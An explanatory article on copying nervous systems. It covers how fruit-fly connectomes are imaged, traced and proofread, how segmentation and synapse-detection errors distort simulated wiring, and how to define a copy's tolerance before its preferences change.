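# How Much Reconstruction Error a Copied Neural System Tolerates Before Its Values Change

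## How a nervous system is copied, and what the copy is meant to keep

Copying a neural system means building a second system that works like a particular original. Neuroscientists can preserve a brain, image it slice by slice and rebuild its wiring in software. Engineers can take an artificial neural network and store its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, at lower precision. They can also train a new system to reproduce the original's outputs without copying its internal structure. Between AI models this is called distillation, and the original is called the teacher and the copy the student. All these methods lose something, and some fill the gaps with guesses. Reconstruction error is any difference between the original and its copy that comes from capturing, correcting or filling in the data.

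A copy with enough reconstruction error will stop pursuing and avoiding the things its original did. Nobody has measured how much error this takes in a copied animal. The closest evidence comes from the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, whose whole brain researchers have mapped and simulated, and from AI models that engineers have tested before and after compression.

### Neurons, synapses and spikes

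The textbook *Neuronal Dynamics* (Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues) divides the typical neuron into three working parts. The dendrites collect signals from other cells, the cell body adds them up, and the axon, a long fiber, carries the result onward. If the summed input passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a voltage pulse of about 100 millivolts that lasts one or two milliseconds. The spikes of any one neuron look alike, so the information is in their number and timing rather than their shape.

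A synapse is the site where the axon of one neuron meets another neuron. At a chemical synapse, the common kind, an arriving spike makes the axon release a neurotransmitter into a tiny gap, which shifts the voltage of the receiving neuron. An excitatory synapse moves that voltage toward the firing threshold, and an inhibitory one moves it away. One spike is seldom enough to make a neuron fire. Gerstner and colleagues estimate that 20 to 50 must arrive within a short window. Some neurons also pass current to each other directly through electrical synapses, also called gap junctions.

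A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. In its simplest form, it is a table of numbers. *Connectomics 2.0*, a feature article on brain simulation in The Transmitter, describes the fly brain's connectome as a matrix with about 139,000 rows and as many columns. Each entry gives the strength of the connection between two neurons, and most entries are zero. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) uses a map that also covers the fly's nerve cord, its counterpart to the spinal cord. That map has 172,433 neurons, 11.75 million connections and 35.7 million synapses, so only about one in 2,500 ordered pairs of neurons is connected, and the average connection has three synapses.

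### From a fixed brain to a running model

Making such a map destroys the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. Technicians fix the tissue chemically to preserve its structure, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometers thick, and image every section, usually with an electron microscope, which can resolve single synapses. Software then aligns the images and groups the parts that appear to belong to the same neuron. This grouping, called segmentation, can produce split errors, which cut one neuron into pieces, and merge errors, which join pieces of different neurons. People or software then find and correct these errors in a step called proofreading.

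Even after proofreading, many synapses lead to fragments that nobody has assigned to a neuron. Completeness is the share of detected synapses whose neurons on both sides are known. Modelers often remove the weakest of the remaining connections because these may be false detections. They do this by setting a synapse floor, the minimum number of synapses a connection needs to stay in the model. The map that Minnick and colleagues used averages three synapses per connection, so a floor of five would remove at least about half of its connections, though a smaller share of its synapses.

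The images also leave out much of what a running model needs. Electron microscopy reveals little about which transmitter a neuron releases, which receptors are on the other side of the synapse, or which ion channels a cell has. Modelers impute these properties, meaning they fill them in from a prediction, an average or a fit. A classifier trained on images of synapses predicts each neuron's transmitter, which determines whether the model treats the neuron as excitatory or inhibitory. Minnick and colleagues had no prediction for 7,213 neurons and treated all their outgoing connections as excitatory. The simulation can start only after these properties are filled in. A computer then updates the state of every neuron step by step, with or without a simulated body to move.

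The resulting model represents one animal at one moment. Adriane Otopalik, a group leader at the Janelia Research Campus, objected in The Transmitter that a connectome contains nothing about how connections change with experience, and "that is what makes a brain a brain". Modelers can add a learning rule, but they have to get it from a source other than the connectome.

### The equation inside the fly models

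Most of the fly simulations rest on a very simple neuron. A cell membrane is a good insulator but not a perfect one. Charge that enters the cell builds up on the membrane as on a capacitor and slowly leaks away as through a resistor. An input current I therefore splits into two parts:

I = (u − u_rest)/R + C du/dt

Here u is the voltage of the neuron, u_rest its resting value, R the resistance of the leak and C the capacity of the membrane. Multiplying by R, and writing τ for RC, gives the form found in the textbook section *Integrate-And-Fire Models*:

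τ du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R I

Without input, the voltage u decays back to rest with time constant τ. When u reaches the threshold, the model records a spike and resets u. This model is called the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, and it consists of leak, summation, threshold and reset.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, put 127,400 of these neurons together into a model of the fly's brain. They replaced the input current with a variable g that jumps whenever a connected neuron fires and then fades:

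τ_m dv/dt = v₀ − v + g and τ_s dg/dt = −g

The resting voltage v₀ is −52 mV and the threshold −45 mV, so a neuron has to climb 7 mV to fire. The membrane time constant τ_m is 20 milliseconds and the synaptic one, τ_s, is 5. After a spike the neuron goes back to −52 mV and stays unresponsive for 2.2 milliseconds. An incoming spike takes effect after a delay of 1.8 milliseconds and changes g by

Δg = s × n × 0.275 mV

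where n is the number of synapses in the connection and s is +1 for an excitatory sender and −1 for an inhibitory one. The figure of 0.275 mV is an imputed value, and the only number in the model that Shiu and colleagues set themselves. They took the rest from earlier recordings, earlier models and the connectome. Every synapse in the brain gets the same strength.

Solving the equations for a single incoming spike shows roughly how much one wiring error matters. The target neuron's voltage peaks about 9 milliseconds after the jump, at roughly 16 percent of Δg. A ten-synapse connection therefore raises the voltage by 0.43 mV. A neuron at rest needs a rise of 7 mV to fire, which would take about 160 synapses with one spike. If segmentation loses that ten-synapse connection, most target neurons will behave as before. The behavior may change if the target is already just under its threshold or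 loses many connections of the same sign.

Shiu and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats every neuron as a point without shape, gives all neurons the same parameters, and leaves out gap junctions, non-spiking neurons, long-range neuropeptides (signaling molecules that act far from the synapse) and internal states such as hunger. *Neuronal Dynamics* has a section on what the bare equation fails to capture even in a single cell, including adaptation, where a neuron fires less under steady input, and bursting.

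The model's omission with the clearest consequence is spontaneous firing. Its neurons fire only when something drives them. In living flies, activating a cell type called Phantom makes the fly extend its proboscis, the feeding tube. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Phantom silences an inhibitory cell, Scapula, which frees a third cell, Roundup, to drive the motor neuron. In the simulation, Scapula is already silent, so inhibiting it changes nothing and the model misses the effect, an error that would occur even if the wiring were copied perfectly.

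### Why the fruit fly is the test case

Even so, 91 percent of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check agreed with experiment. The figure is 84 percent without one large screen, in which most cell types had no effect and correct predictions were easy. The predictions could be checked because biologists can breed flies in which light switches a chosen cell type on or off, then watch what the animal does. Biologists already know the behavioral role of many single cell types. Hardly any other animal has both a complete map and such a good way of checking it.

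A model of a whole insect nervous system fits on a single graphics processor, and the alternatives to insects are all worse in some respect. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about ten published connectomes, but Minnick and colleagues point to measurements in which its signals spread differently than its anatomy predicts. In the mouse, the largest densely reconstructed volume is a cubic millimeter of visual cortex, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The largest human sample is about as big, and proofreaders have finished 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

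Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90 percent of the neurons in the animal's brain. The model by Shiu and colleagues just qualifies, with 127,400 neurons compared with 139,248 in the later model from *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (2026). *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a general paper on brain modeling, also accepts it as a true whole-brain model, but notes that the brain is small and the simulated neurons are very crude. Thomas Clandinin, a neurobiologist at Stanford, compared recordings from the fly's visual system with predictions from the wiring. Clandinin told The Transmitter that such simulations give a "sketch" of what a brain area does but are not useful at finer resolution.

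### Behavior, disposition and value

A system's behavior is what it does, while its dispositions are what it would do under given conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise. A value, as used here, is a stable disposition to pursue or avoid something across many situations, including new ones. A copy can match its original on everything anyone has observed and still have different dispositions, and the fly simulations include an example.

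Flies learn about odors in a part of the brain called the mushroom body. Some of its output neurons drive the fly toward an odor and others drive it away, and valence is the balance between the two. In a simulation by Minnick and colleagues, an untrained fly has a valence of 1.41 and walks to the source of the odor. A weak dose of aversive training lowers the valence to 0.44, and all 20 simulated flies still reach the source. When the learning rate is three times as high, the valence falls to −0.21 and none of the flies reach the source.

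A fly with a valence of 1.41 and a fly with a valence of 0.44 would look identical to someone who recorded only arrivals. If an unpleasant experience then lowered both valences by 0.5, they would fall to 0.91 and −0.06. Nobody ran exactly this comparison, but two other runs by Minnick and colleagues suggest that the first fly would still reach the sources in the arena and the second would not. Flies whose valence the researchers held at 0.7 reached every source, while flies held at 0 walked normally but reached none.

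A fly can be used to study the simpler things people call values. It is born with preferences, such as accepting sugar and refusing bitter food, and the model of Shiu and colleagues includes the circuits for both. It also learns aversions, and the 2026 odor-learning model is a study of how a simulated brain does this. These are real dispositions to pursue and avoid, but they are narrow. A valence measured for one odor in one arena is little evidence of how stable or general the disposition is, and in the odor-learning model the researchers themselves wrote the rule that converts valence into a turn.

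Flies have no known counterpart to reflective or moral values. A person can disapprove of a desire, keep a promise to their own disadvantage, or revise a principle after an argument. No fly experiment tests for these abilities, so a good result in flies would not show that they survive copying. A bad result would be more informative, because a method that fails to preserve a simple aversion would be hard to trust with moral values.

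### What counts as a successful copy

The vocabulary for judging brain copies comes largely from the technical report *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008). It distinguishes simulation, which mimics outward results, from emulation, which also mimics the internal processes that cause them. Zanichelli and colleagues adopt this distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and stated opinions very well, but a diary holds far too little information to reconstruct the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there is none.

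Sandberg and Bostrom then order the possible achievements by ambition.

| Criterion | Name | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the objects at one size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution three-dimensional scan of the brain |
| 2 | Brain database | Scan and parts list combined into one map |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | Basic activity typical of the species, such as a sleeping or waking state |
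| 4 | Species generic brain emulation | The full range of behavior and learning typical of the species |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity characteristic of one particular brain, with most of its memories and skills |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a particular social role, such as a job |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Subjective experience of the same kind as the original's |
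| 6c | Personal identity emulation | Being a continuation of the original person |

A taste for sugar belongs to criterion 4 because nearly every fly has it, while an aversion that one fly learned last week belongs to criterion 5. Much of what people would want to keep of their own values belongs to criterion 5 or to the sixth group, which Sandberg and Bostrom list for completeness but set aside as poorly understood and hard to test.

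They classify the amount of detail in the model separately, using eleven levels. Level 1 describes a brain as abstract processing modules, level 2 as connected regions and level 3 as populations of neurons with averaged activity. Level 4 is the spiking network. Level 5 adds ion channels and currents within each cell, level 6 adds the concentrations of transmitters and other chemicals, and levels 7 to 11 add finer detail, from proteins and single molecules to quantum interactions. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, the experts' consensus guess for a human brain was levels 4 to 6. John Fiala, a participant, thought level 4 was the minimum for capturing what is specific to an individual and level 6 was probably necessary for the rest. Integrate-and-fire models of the fly are at level 4, the least detailed in that range, and those with fixed synapses leave out some of what that level includes.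 No experiment has settled the question since, and Zanichelli and colleagues still list which biological details are necessary as unresolved.

The levels assume what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that at some level of detail, what happens below it stops affecting what happens above. Computers have this property, since their logic can be followed without tracking electric currents, but turbulent fluids do not. Brains may or may not have it, and Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions. If scale separation fails, no scan that leaves out the smaller scale can yield an emulation, however carefully people proofread it.

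Zanichelli and colleagues replace the single scale of detail with seven: accuracy of the connections, share of neurons included, cell types, plasticity, accuracy of the single neuron, neuromodulation and time resolution. A model must reach a certain level on these to count as a "minimal brain emulation". Separate scales can show that a model is strong in one respect and lacking in another, as the fly models are, with a measured connectome but no neuromodulation. A model can reach the minimum without being a good copy, because they define faithfulness separately, as the degree to which the model's predictions match the living reference.

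*Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) discusses how to measure a copy's faithfulness. Linssen and Koene belong to the Carboncopies Foundation, which works toward mind uploading, and they assume that uploading will succeed. They argue that a builder faces many choices, from the length of the time step to the number of bits per synapse, that theory cannot determine which of these matter, and that small effects may add up. They therefore propose running the finished copy through a battery of tests and defining fidelity as how closely its results match those of the original. Some tests would measure network activity, such as firing rates and correlations between neurons. Others would measure behavior, using mazes, memory tasks, language, and planning. Because the aim is to match the original rather than to score high, the copy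 of a dyslexic person should be dyslexic.

The proposal could be carried out, and Linssen and Koene name most of its limits themselves. A test has to give consistent results and measure what it claims to measure, no agreed battery of tests exists, and they consider passing even a comprehensive one necessary but not sufficient. Most of the tests they list measure skills, so they could miss a change in values, since a copy could keep every skill of the original while its aims changed. Linssen and Koene also expect goals and desires to shift once a person has left a biological body, so they suggest testing right after the upload, before the effects of a new life mix with the effects of a bad copy.

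### Tolerance, and where to set the limit

Tolerance turns these ideas into a number. Let e be the size of the reconstruction error, D(e) the distance between copy and original on one chosen property, and L the largest distance one is prepared to accept. The tolerance is the largest e that keeps D at or below L:

e* = max { e : D(e) ≤ L }

Measured curves fluctuate, so D may rise above L and then fall back below it at a larger error. In that case, the cautious choice is the largest e before D first rises above L.

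The number is meaningful only if we know which property it measures. If we treat the simulated fly with valence 0.44 as a flawed copy of the one with valence 1.41, D is zero when measured by arrivals at the odor, but 0.97 when measured by valence, more than two thirds of the original value. The kind of error matters as well. Independent errors vary at random from part to part and tend to cancel, while systematic errors push many parts the same way. An error in the strength that all synapses share is fully systematic, and according to Minnick and colleagues, the model of Shiu and colleagues was robust to a 30 percent change in it. This shows a limited tolerance, for a simple feeding response and one kind of error.

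Sandberg and Bostrom offer two yardsticks for L. The first is the original brain's own variation. Because brains are noisy, the same brain never runs the same way twice. If the copy's error is smaller than this noise, nobody could in practice distinguish what the copy does from what the original might have done. The second yardstick is the difference between individuals. Criterion 5 requires the copy to be more similar to the original brain "than any other brain". This could mean that the copy must be closer to the original than any other individual is, or that it must be closer to the original than to any other individual.

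An invented example shows how far apart these limits can be. A fly chooses between two odors 100 times and picks the first odor 80 times. Its score varies by about 4 points from day to day. Of twenty other flies, the most similar scores 68, 12 points lower. Researchers then build copies with more and more connections missing at random, and the score drops as follows.

| Connections missing (e) | Score of the copy | Distance from the original (D) |
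|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79 | 1 |
| 2% | 77 | 3 |
| 5% | 75 | 5 |
| 10% | 69 | 11 |
| 20% | 50 | 30 |

If the limit L is set by the fly's own variation, L is 4 and the tolerance, among the errors tested, is 2 percent. If the copy only has to be closer to the original than the nearest other fly is, L is just under 12 and the tolerance is 10 percent. But the copy at 10 percent error scores 69, which is eleven points from its original and one point from the other fly. It fails a stricter standard, which requires a copy to be closer to its original than to the other fly. To meet that standard, a copy must stay within half the gap between the two flies, so L is just under 6 and the tolerance is 5 percent.

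Using individual differences as the standard has a weakness that does not show in a sample of twenty flies. Among several thousand, some other fly would also score 80, the gap would shrink to nothing, and no copy could pass. One preference does not identify an individual, so the comparison is usable only when it covers many properties at once. The fly's own variation also depends on the period over which it is measured. Its score moves by 4 points from one day to the next, but may move by 40 over a period in which the fly learns something. A 40-point limit would let through a copy that had lost the preference altogether.

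## Reading the wiring from images and correcting the mistakes

In real connectomes, connections are missing in patterns, not at random as in the invented example of the fly and its flawed copies. The patterns depend on how a team images the tissue, traces the cells and decides which mistakes to fix.

Most of the evidence comes from three maps of the adult fruit fly. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presented FlyWire, which covers the brain of one female. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues) presented a map of the brain and nerve cord of a male, usually called the male CNS (central nervous system). It appeared as a preprint in 2025, and the journal Cell published the final version in September 2026. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* presented BANC (Brain And Nerve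 Cord), which covers a female. Minnick and colleagues built their simulated fly on BANC.

The BANC and male CNS images differ in resolution. The BANC team cut its fly into 7,010 sections, each 45 nanometers thick, and imaged them with pixels 4 nanometers wide. The male CNS team milled its sample away 8 nanometers at a time, which took seven microscopes 13 months and produced 160 trillion cubic voxels (three-dimensional pixels). A fiber 100 nanometers wide that runs parallel to the cut therefore appears in about twelve layers of the male CNS but only two or three BANC sections, where a single damaged section can hide much of it. Zanichelli and colleagues identify misaligned images as a dominant cause of tracing errors, and missing sections as a primary cause of the errors that people have to fix by hand.

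### Tracing a neuron

The male CNS team traced its neurons with flood-filling networks, a method that *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes as starting at one pixel and finding all the others that belong to the same object. The software first picks a seed, a voxel inside a cell and well away from any membrane. A convolutional neural network, a type commonly used to analyze images, then receives two small blocks of data centered on the seed: the image, and a mask that holds the current estimate of which voxels belong to the cell. At first the mask contains only the seed. The network outputs an improved mask, which gives each voxel's probability of belonging to the cell. Wherever the probability is high near a face of the block, the software shifts the block in that direction and runs the network again on the new piece of image and the mask so far. It repeats this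 until no face has a high enough probability. The software then marks the object as finished, picks a new seed among the voxels not yet assigned to an object, and starts over.

If a fiber thins to a few voxels or a section is missing, the probabilities drop and the filling stops early, which produces a split error. A faint membrane can let the filling leak into the next cell, which produces a merge error. Leaks tend to grow because the leaked voxels become part of the mask that the network receives at the next step.

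A later step, agglomeration, scores pairs of neighboring segments and joins those above a threshold. Raising the threshold causes more splits but fewer merges. *Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) reports roughly 90 million segments in the segmentation of the male CNS. That is about 540 per neuron, though most are tiny scraps.

### Finding the synapses and their owners

A fly synapse usually has one sender and several receivers. The sending side contains a dense structure called a T-bar for its shape, and *Fully-Automatic Synapse Prediction and Validation on a Large Data Set* has pictures of T-bars facing several postsynaptic sites at once. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* counts 9.5 million T-bars and 64 million postsynaptic sites, or 6.7 per T-bar, in the hemibrain, an earlier map of part of the fly's central brain. FlyWire follows the usual convention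 of counting each pairing of a sending and a receiving site as one synapse.

For both BANC and the male CNS, one network marks the sending sites and another marks the receiving sites, and software then pairs them. SimpSyn, the detector in *Towards Generalized Synapse Detection Across Invertebrate Species* (2025), uses a single network that draws a small sphere around each site, and infers the pairing afterward. In every case, the last step assigns each site to the segment that contains it, so even a perfectly detected synapse goes to the wrong neuron if the segment is wrong or the site lies just across a membrane. In the connection list that Minnick and colleagues used, 4 percent of the synapses join a neuron to itself, and the BANC team expects most of these to be assignment errors.

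A synapse detector's recall is the share of real synapses it finds, and its precision is the share of its detections that are real. The BANC detector has a recall of 0.78 and a precision of 0.87, so it misses 22 of every 100 real synapses, and 13 of every 100 it reports are false. The male CNS detector has a recall of 0.81 and a precision of 0.82. Berg and colleagues measured these two values by having people label every synapse in 114 small cubes of tissue, which were spread over 81 regions and contained 16,870 postsynaptic sites.

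Averages like these hide large differences between cell types. The first detector for the male CNS missed many synapses in the lamina, the outermost part of the visual system, because some T-bars there have a different shape and the detector's training examples included few of them, so the team had to train an extra detector for that region. *New Synapse Detection in the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* traces detection problems in FlyWire to neurons with dark interiors, synapses between two axons, and complicated synapses with many partners.

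Errors in Kenyon cells matter most for preferences. These are the mushroom body neurons whose activity represents an odor and whose output synapses weaken when the fly learns to avoid it. In BANC the average Kenyon cell has only 36.6 detected output synapses, compared with about 200 in an earlier map of the whole brain. Two flies do differ somewhat, but a factor of five is hard to explain by anything except missed synapses. This shortfall can't be seen from the recall of 0.78 for the whole map. Minnick and colleagues, who report these figures from the BANC team, did not correct for the difference.

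### How each error changes the wiring

A missed synapse makes a connection weaker than it was in the animal. A false synapse strengthens a connection or creates one that never existed, usually with only one or two synapses. Each of these errors changes the wiring between only one pair of neurons.

Segmentation errors affect more of the map. In FlyWire, the median neuron receives input from 11 neurons and sends output to 13, counting only connections with at least five synapses, so 11 × 13 = 143 two-step routes pass through it. If a split cuts off the twig that carries one of the 13 outputs, the map loses 11 of those routes. If the software instead merges the neuron with another that has the same number of inputs and outputs but different partners, the merged cell has 22 inputs and 26 outputs, which makes 572 routes. The two real cells had 286 between them, so half of the merged cell's routes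 are false. In a simulation, either cell's inputs would drive both cells' targets, and if one neuron was excitatory and the other inhibitory, half of the outputs would also have the wrong sign.

A split can also be a serious error if it falls near the cell body and removes half the neuron. But a large loose fragment is easy to spot, since a computer can sort fragments by number of synapses. Merged neurons, by contrast, may look like one large, oddly shaped cell.

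Projects prefer splits mainly because they are easier to repair. Huang and colleagues write that merges generally take more manual effort to correct, so engineers often tune segmentation to make few of them and accept extra splits. A person repairs a split by looking at one contact between two fragments and deciding whether they belong to the same cell. Repairing a merge requires finding where the two cells touch and then working out which branches belong to each.

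This choice affects the finished map because nobody repairs all the splits, so the remaining errors are mostly omissions. Dorkenwald and colleagues say the same of synapse detection in FlyWire and the hemibrain, where missed synapses outnumber false ones. A simulation built on such a map is therefore more likely to give a neuron too little input than input from neurons that don't actually connect to it, and this shortfall is a systematic error.

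### A six-synapse connection and a floor of five

FlyWire normally counts a connection between two neurons only if it has at least five synapses, although a companion study of the visual system found a threshold of two sufficient there. The five-synapse threshold leaves 2.7 million connections among 134,181 neurons, so about 5,000 of the map's 139,255 neurons have no connections left.

Along with false connections, the floor removes real ones. Take a connection that has six synapses in the animal, and a detector with BANC's recall of 0.78 that misses each synapse independently of the rest. The connection survives if the detector finds all six or exactly five:

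P(survives) = 0.78⁶ + 6 × 0.78⁵ × 0.22 = 0.225 + 0.381 = 0.606

It falls below the floor about 39 percent of the time. The second column of the table gives the same calculation for other sizes. The third gives the results if all the synapses of the connection sit on a single branch of the receiving neuron and tracing loses that branch 22 percent of the time.

| Real synapses in the connection | Dropped, if misses are independent | Dropped, if all sit on one branch |
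|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71% | 22% |
| 6 | 39% | 22% |
| 7 | 18% | 22% |
| 8 | 8% | 22% |
| 10 | 1% | 22% |
| 20 | less than 0.001% | 22% |

In both columns, an average of 22 percent of the synapses are lost, but different connections disappear. Independent misses eliminate weak connections but rarely strong ones. Losing a branch removes every synapse on it, so a connection of twenty synapses is as vulnerable as a connection of five.

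Dorkenwald and colleagues expect accuracy to be high for connections with several synapses, provided that the errors are statistically independent. *SynEM, automated synapse detection for connectomics*, a study of mouse cortex, similarly assumes that false detections are scattered at random over the map. It estimates a precision of 98.5 percent for whole connections, with 97.1 percent of the real ones found. These are reasonable estimates of a detector's accuracy on connections between fully traced neurons, but they don't account for missing branches.

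The harm done by missing branches depends on where a neuron's partners make contact. *The connectome of an insect brain*, which maps the brain of a fly larva, leaves 25 percent of synaptic sites unlinked to any neuron, mostly on small dendritic fragments. It argues that this rarely hides a strong connection, because earlier work found that a neuron contacts the same partner on several branches. If we put ten of the twenty synapses on one branch and ten on another, and lose each branch independently 22 percent of the time, the connection disappears in 5 percent of cases. In another 34 percent, it survives at half its real strength. The larva argument therefore holds up for identifying which neurons are strongly connected, but it is less reassuring for a simulation, which also needs the strengths of those connections.

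Errors tied to a cell type are not independent, and extra branches cannot compensate for them. If BANC contains 18 percent of a Kenyon cell's output synapses, a connection from that cell needs about 27 real synapses to reach a count of five on average.

### Correcting the map by hand

Proofreaders on the fly projects at Janelia, the research campus that led the male CNS project, use three main workflows. In cleaving, which comes first, a proofreader cuts apart a segment that contains parts of several neurons. In focused proofreading, the software presents pairs of neighboring segments that the segmentation scored just below the threshold for joining, and the proofreader accepts or rejects each join. Orphan linking is slower because the proofreader gets a loose fragment with no suggestion about where it belongs and has to follow it through the images until it meets an identified neuron.

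Berg and colleagues also attached stray cell bodies to their fibers at the start, and traced the main branches of every large segment after the cleaving. At the end, proofreaders compared neurons of the same type. If a cell lacks a branch that its counterpart on the other side of the brain has, the branch has probably been split off by mistake. This comparison can mislead, because real animals are not perfectly symmetrical. One visual neuron was missing from one side of the male fly, which Berg and colleagues attributed to an error in the fly's development.

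Correcting the mistakes is slow work. FlyWire took about three million edits. For BANC, 155 proofreaders put in 38.6 person-years over about three and a half years. The table compares the three maps. The male CNS figures come from the 2025 preprint.

| | BANC | Male CNS | FlyWire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Female brain and nerve cord | Male brain and nerve cord | Female brain |
| Neurons | 155,916 | 166,691 | 139,255 |
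| Sending sites attached to a known neuron | 74% | 94% | 93.7% |
| Receiving sites attached to a known neuron | 23% | 42% | 44.7% |
| Completeness (both sides known) | 18% | 40.1% | about 42% |
| Proofreading effort | 38.6 person-years | 44 person-years | 33 person-years |

FlyWire's completeness is its 54.5 million synapses between identified neurons divided by the roughly 130 million detected. BANC's neuron count includes some neurons that are only roughly proofread. In all three maps, completeness is close to the product of the two rows above it, as Berg and colleagues also noticed, so the receiving side limits it. Most receiving sites sit on thin twigs, which are harder to trace than the thick fibers where T-bars sit.

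The twigs also explain how FlyWire can look nearly perfect when measured by volume. Dorkenwald and colleagues put 826 finished neurons through an extra round of proofreading, and the result agreed with the earlier version to 99.2 percent by volume. Twigs have so little volume that a neuron can have almost all of its volume in place and still lack more than half of its inputs.

Detection also misses some synapses. Multiplying recall by completeness suggests that about 14 percent of the real synapses in BANC end up in the usable wiring, and about 32 percent in the male CNS. This estimate is rough because it assumes that detection and tracing fail independently.

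*The cyborg fly* (2026), a simulation study of both maps, used 41.8 million synapses from BANC and 124.2 million from the male CNS after removing self-connections. Because the two animals have about the same number of neurons, the average BANC neuron would receive about a third as much input as the average male CNS neuron in a model that gives every synapse the same fixed strength. That drop of about two-thirds is far larger than the 30 percent change in synaptic strength that the model of Shiu and colleagues withstood.

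If the loss were uniform, tripling the strength of every synapse would repair it. The BANC team found that, once it expressed synapse counts as proportions, the connections between matched cell types agreed strongly with those in other maps. This supports rescaling for the typical connection, but rescaling would not help the Kenyon cells, which have lost much more than most.

### Automating the decisions

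Huang and colleagues used the large record of decisions from those person-years of proofreading to train software for the male CNS. Their network, Autoproof, takes the image around the point where two segments touch, with each segment marked, and outputs a score for joining them. The team trained it on 40,000 past decisions from focused proofreading and tested it on 20,000 others, of which 20 percent were correct joins.

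On the test set it reached 90 percent precision at 90 percent recall. If 20 of 100 candidate pairs were correct joins, it would flag 20 pairs, and 18 of them would be right. A proofreader who checked only the flagged pairs would find 90 percent of the correct joins with 20 percent of the effort. A person still approves each join, so no new errors enter the map. This reduction in effort applies to focused proofreading, not to cleaving or orphan linking.

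In the second use, no one checked the individual joins. About a million loose fragments with 10 to 100 synapses were too small for anyone to examine. Autoproof compared each fragment with the proofread neurons it touched, and the team accepted the 200,000 best joins automatically. This raised completeness by 1.3 percentage points and replaced about four person-years of work.

Proofreaders reviewed a sample of 2,000 proposed joins, and the team chose a cutoff with an expected error rate under 3 percent. Up to 6,000 of the accepted joins may therefore be wrong. These would be merge errors, which segmentation is tuned to avoid, but small ones. Each fragment carried an average of 12 receiving sites, so 6,000 wrong joins would misplace about 72,000 of the 312 million sites. The 3 percent figure is somewhat uncertain, because it is based on one proofreader's judgments and the two reviewers did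 not always agree.

General-purpose AI models started out well behind people at this work. *ConnectomeBench* (Brown, Kirjner and colleagues, 2025) tested language models that accept images on pictures of reconstructed segments. With some rules of thumb in its instructions, the best model, o4-mini, correctly judged whether two fragments of a fly neuron belonged together 75 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for trained students. It spotted merge errors with 63 percent accuracy, compared with 74 percent for the students and 50 percent for guessing. People also find merges harder to see than splits, which is another reason to avoid merge errors.

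Models trained on the task closed the gap within about a year. In *ConnectomeBench2*, Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) released 716,485 expert decisions from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly, and trained a vision network on them that matched human accuracy at correcting splits and identifying merges. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) then ran language models on the same data. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, given no examples to learn from, scored between 57 and 73 percent. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned smaller open models on the full data, and these reached about 95 percent on splits and 91 percent on merges, the same as a network built for the purpose.

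A model that scores 95 percent can still accept too many wrong joins. The score Li and colleagues report is balanced accuracy, the average of the scores on the "yes" and the "no" cases. Suppose a model is right 95 percent of the time on both, and it is given 1,000 candidate pairs of which 200 are correct joins, the proportion in Autoproof's test. It accepts 190 correct joins and 40 wrong ones, so 17 percent of the joins it accepts are wrong, while Huang and colleagues would tolerate 3 percent. A stricter cutoff would lower the error but leave more fragments unattached. After a merge is detected, somebody also has to decide where to cut, and *ContactCut* (2026) is one of the methods aimed at that step.

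A better first segmentation would leave fewer mistakes to correct. PATHFINDER, Google's current system, first finds segments of neurons, then proposes ways to assemble them and scores how plausible the resulting shapes are. On axons in mouse cortex, it makes about a tenth as many errors as the previous best method. *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026) describes a generator that was trained on 1,795 verified mouse axons and produced millions of artificial ones, which experts could not tell from real fragments. When artificial shapes made up 10 percent of PATHFINDER's training data, its errors fell by 4.4 percent, mainly because it made fewer merges.

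Januszewski and Rieger estimate that this small improvement would save 157 person-years of proofreading on a whole mouse brain. If the labor is proportional to the number of errors, proofreading the mouse brain would still take about 3,400 person-years, nearly eighty times as much as the male fly required.

### When to stop

No project corrects everything. The male CNS team tried to trace every fragment with at least 100 synaptic connections, and lowered that threshold to 50 in the central brain and the right optic lobe. Autoproof then extended the work to fragments with at least 10 connections in the central brain and the nerve cord. To check for missing neurons, the team counted cell nuclei. Of 141,780 neuronal nuclei, 98.9 percent lay in a proofread cell, and the totals agreed with earlier maps.

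So the stopping rule makes the list of neurons much more reliable than the connections between them. A size limit treats all fragments with 40 synapses alike, whether they add a little to an already strong connection or contain the only link between two neurons. The rule is a sensible way to use limited labor. Berg and colleagues report that the finished map still has 84.6 million orphan fragments. Most contain very few synapses, but 5,329 have 100 or more, and proofreaders could not attach them because the images were damaged or the shapes too complicated.

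FlyWire remains open for corrections, and BANC is still growing. The BANC tissue lacks the lamina and its roughly 9,390 neurons, which proofreading cannot recover.

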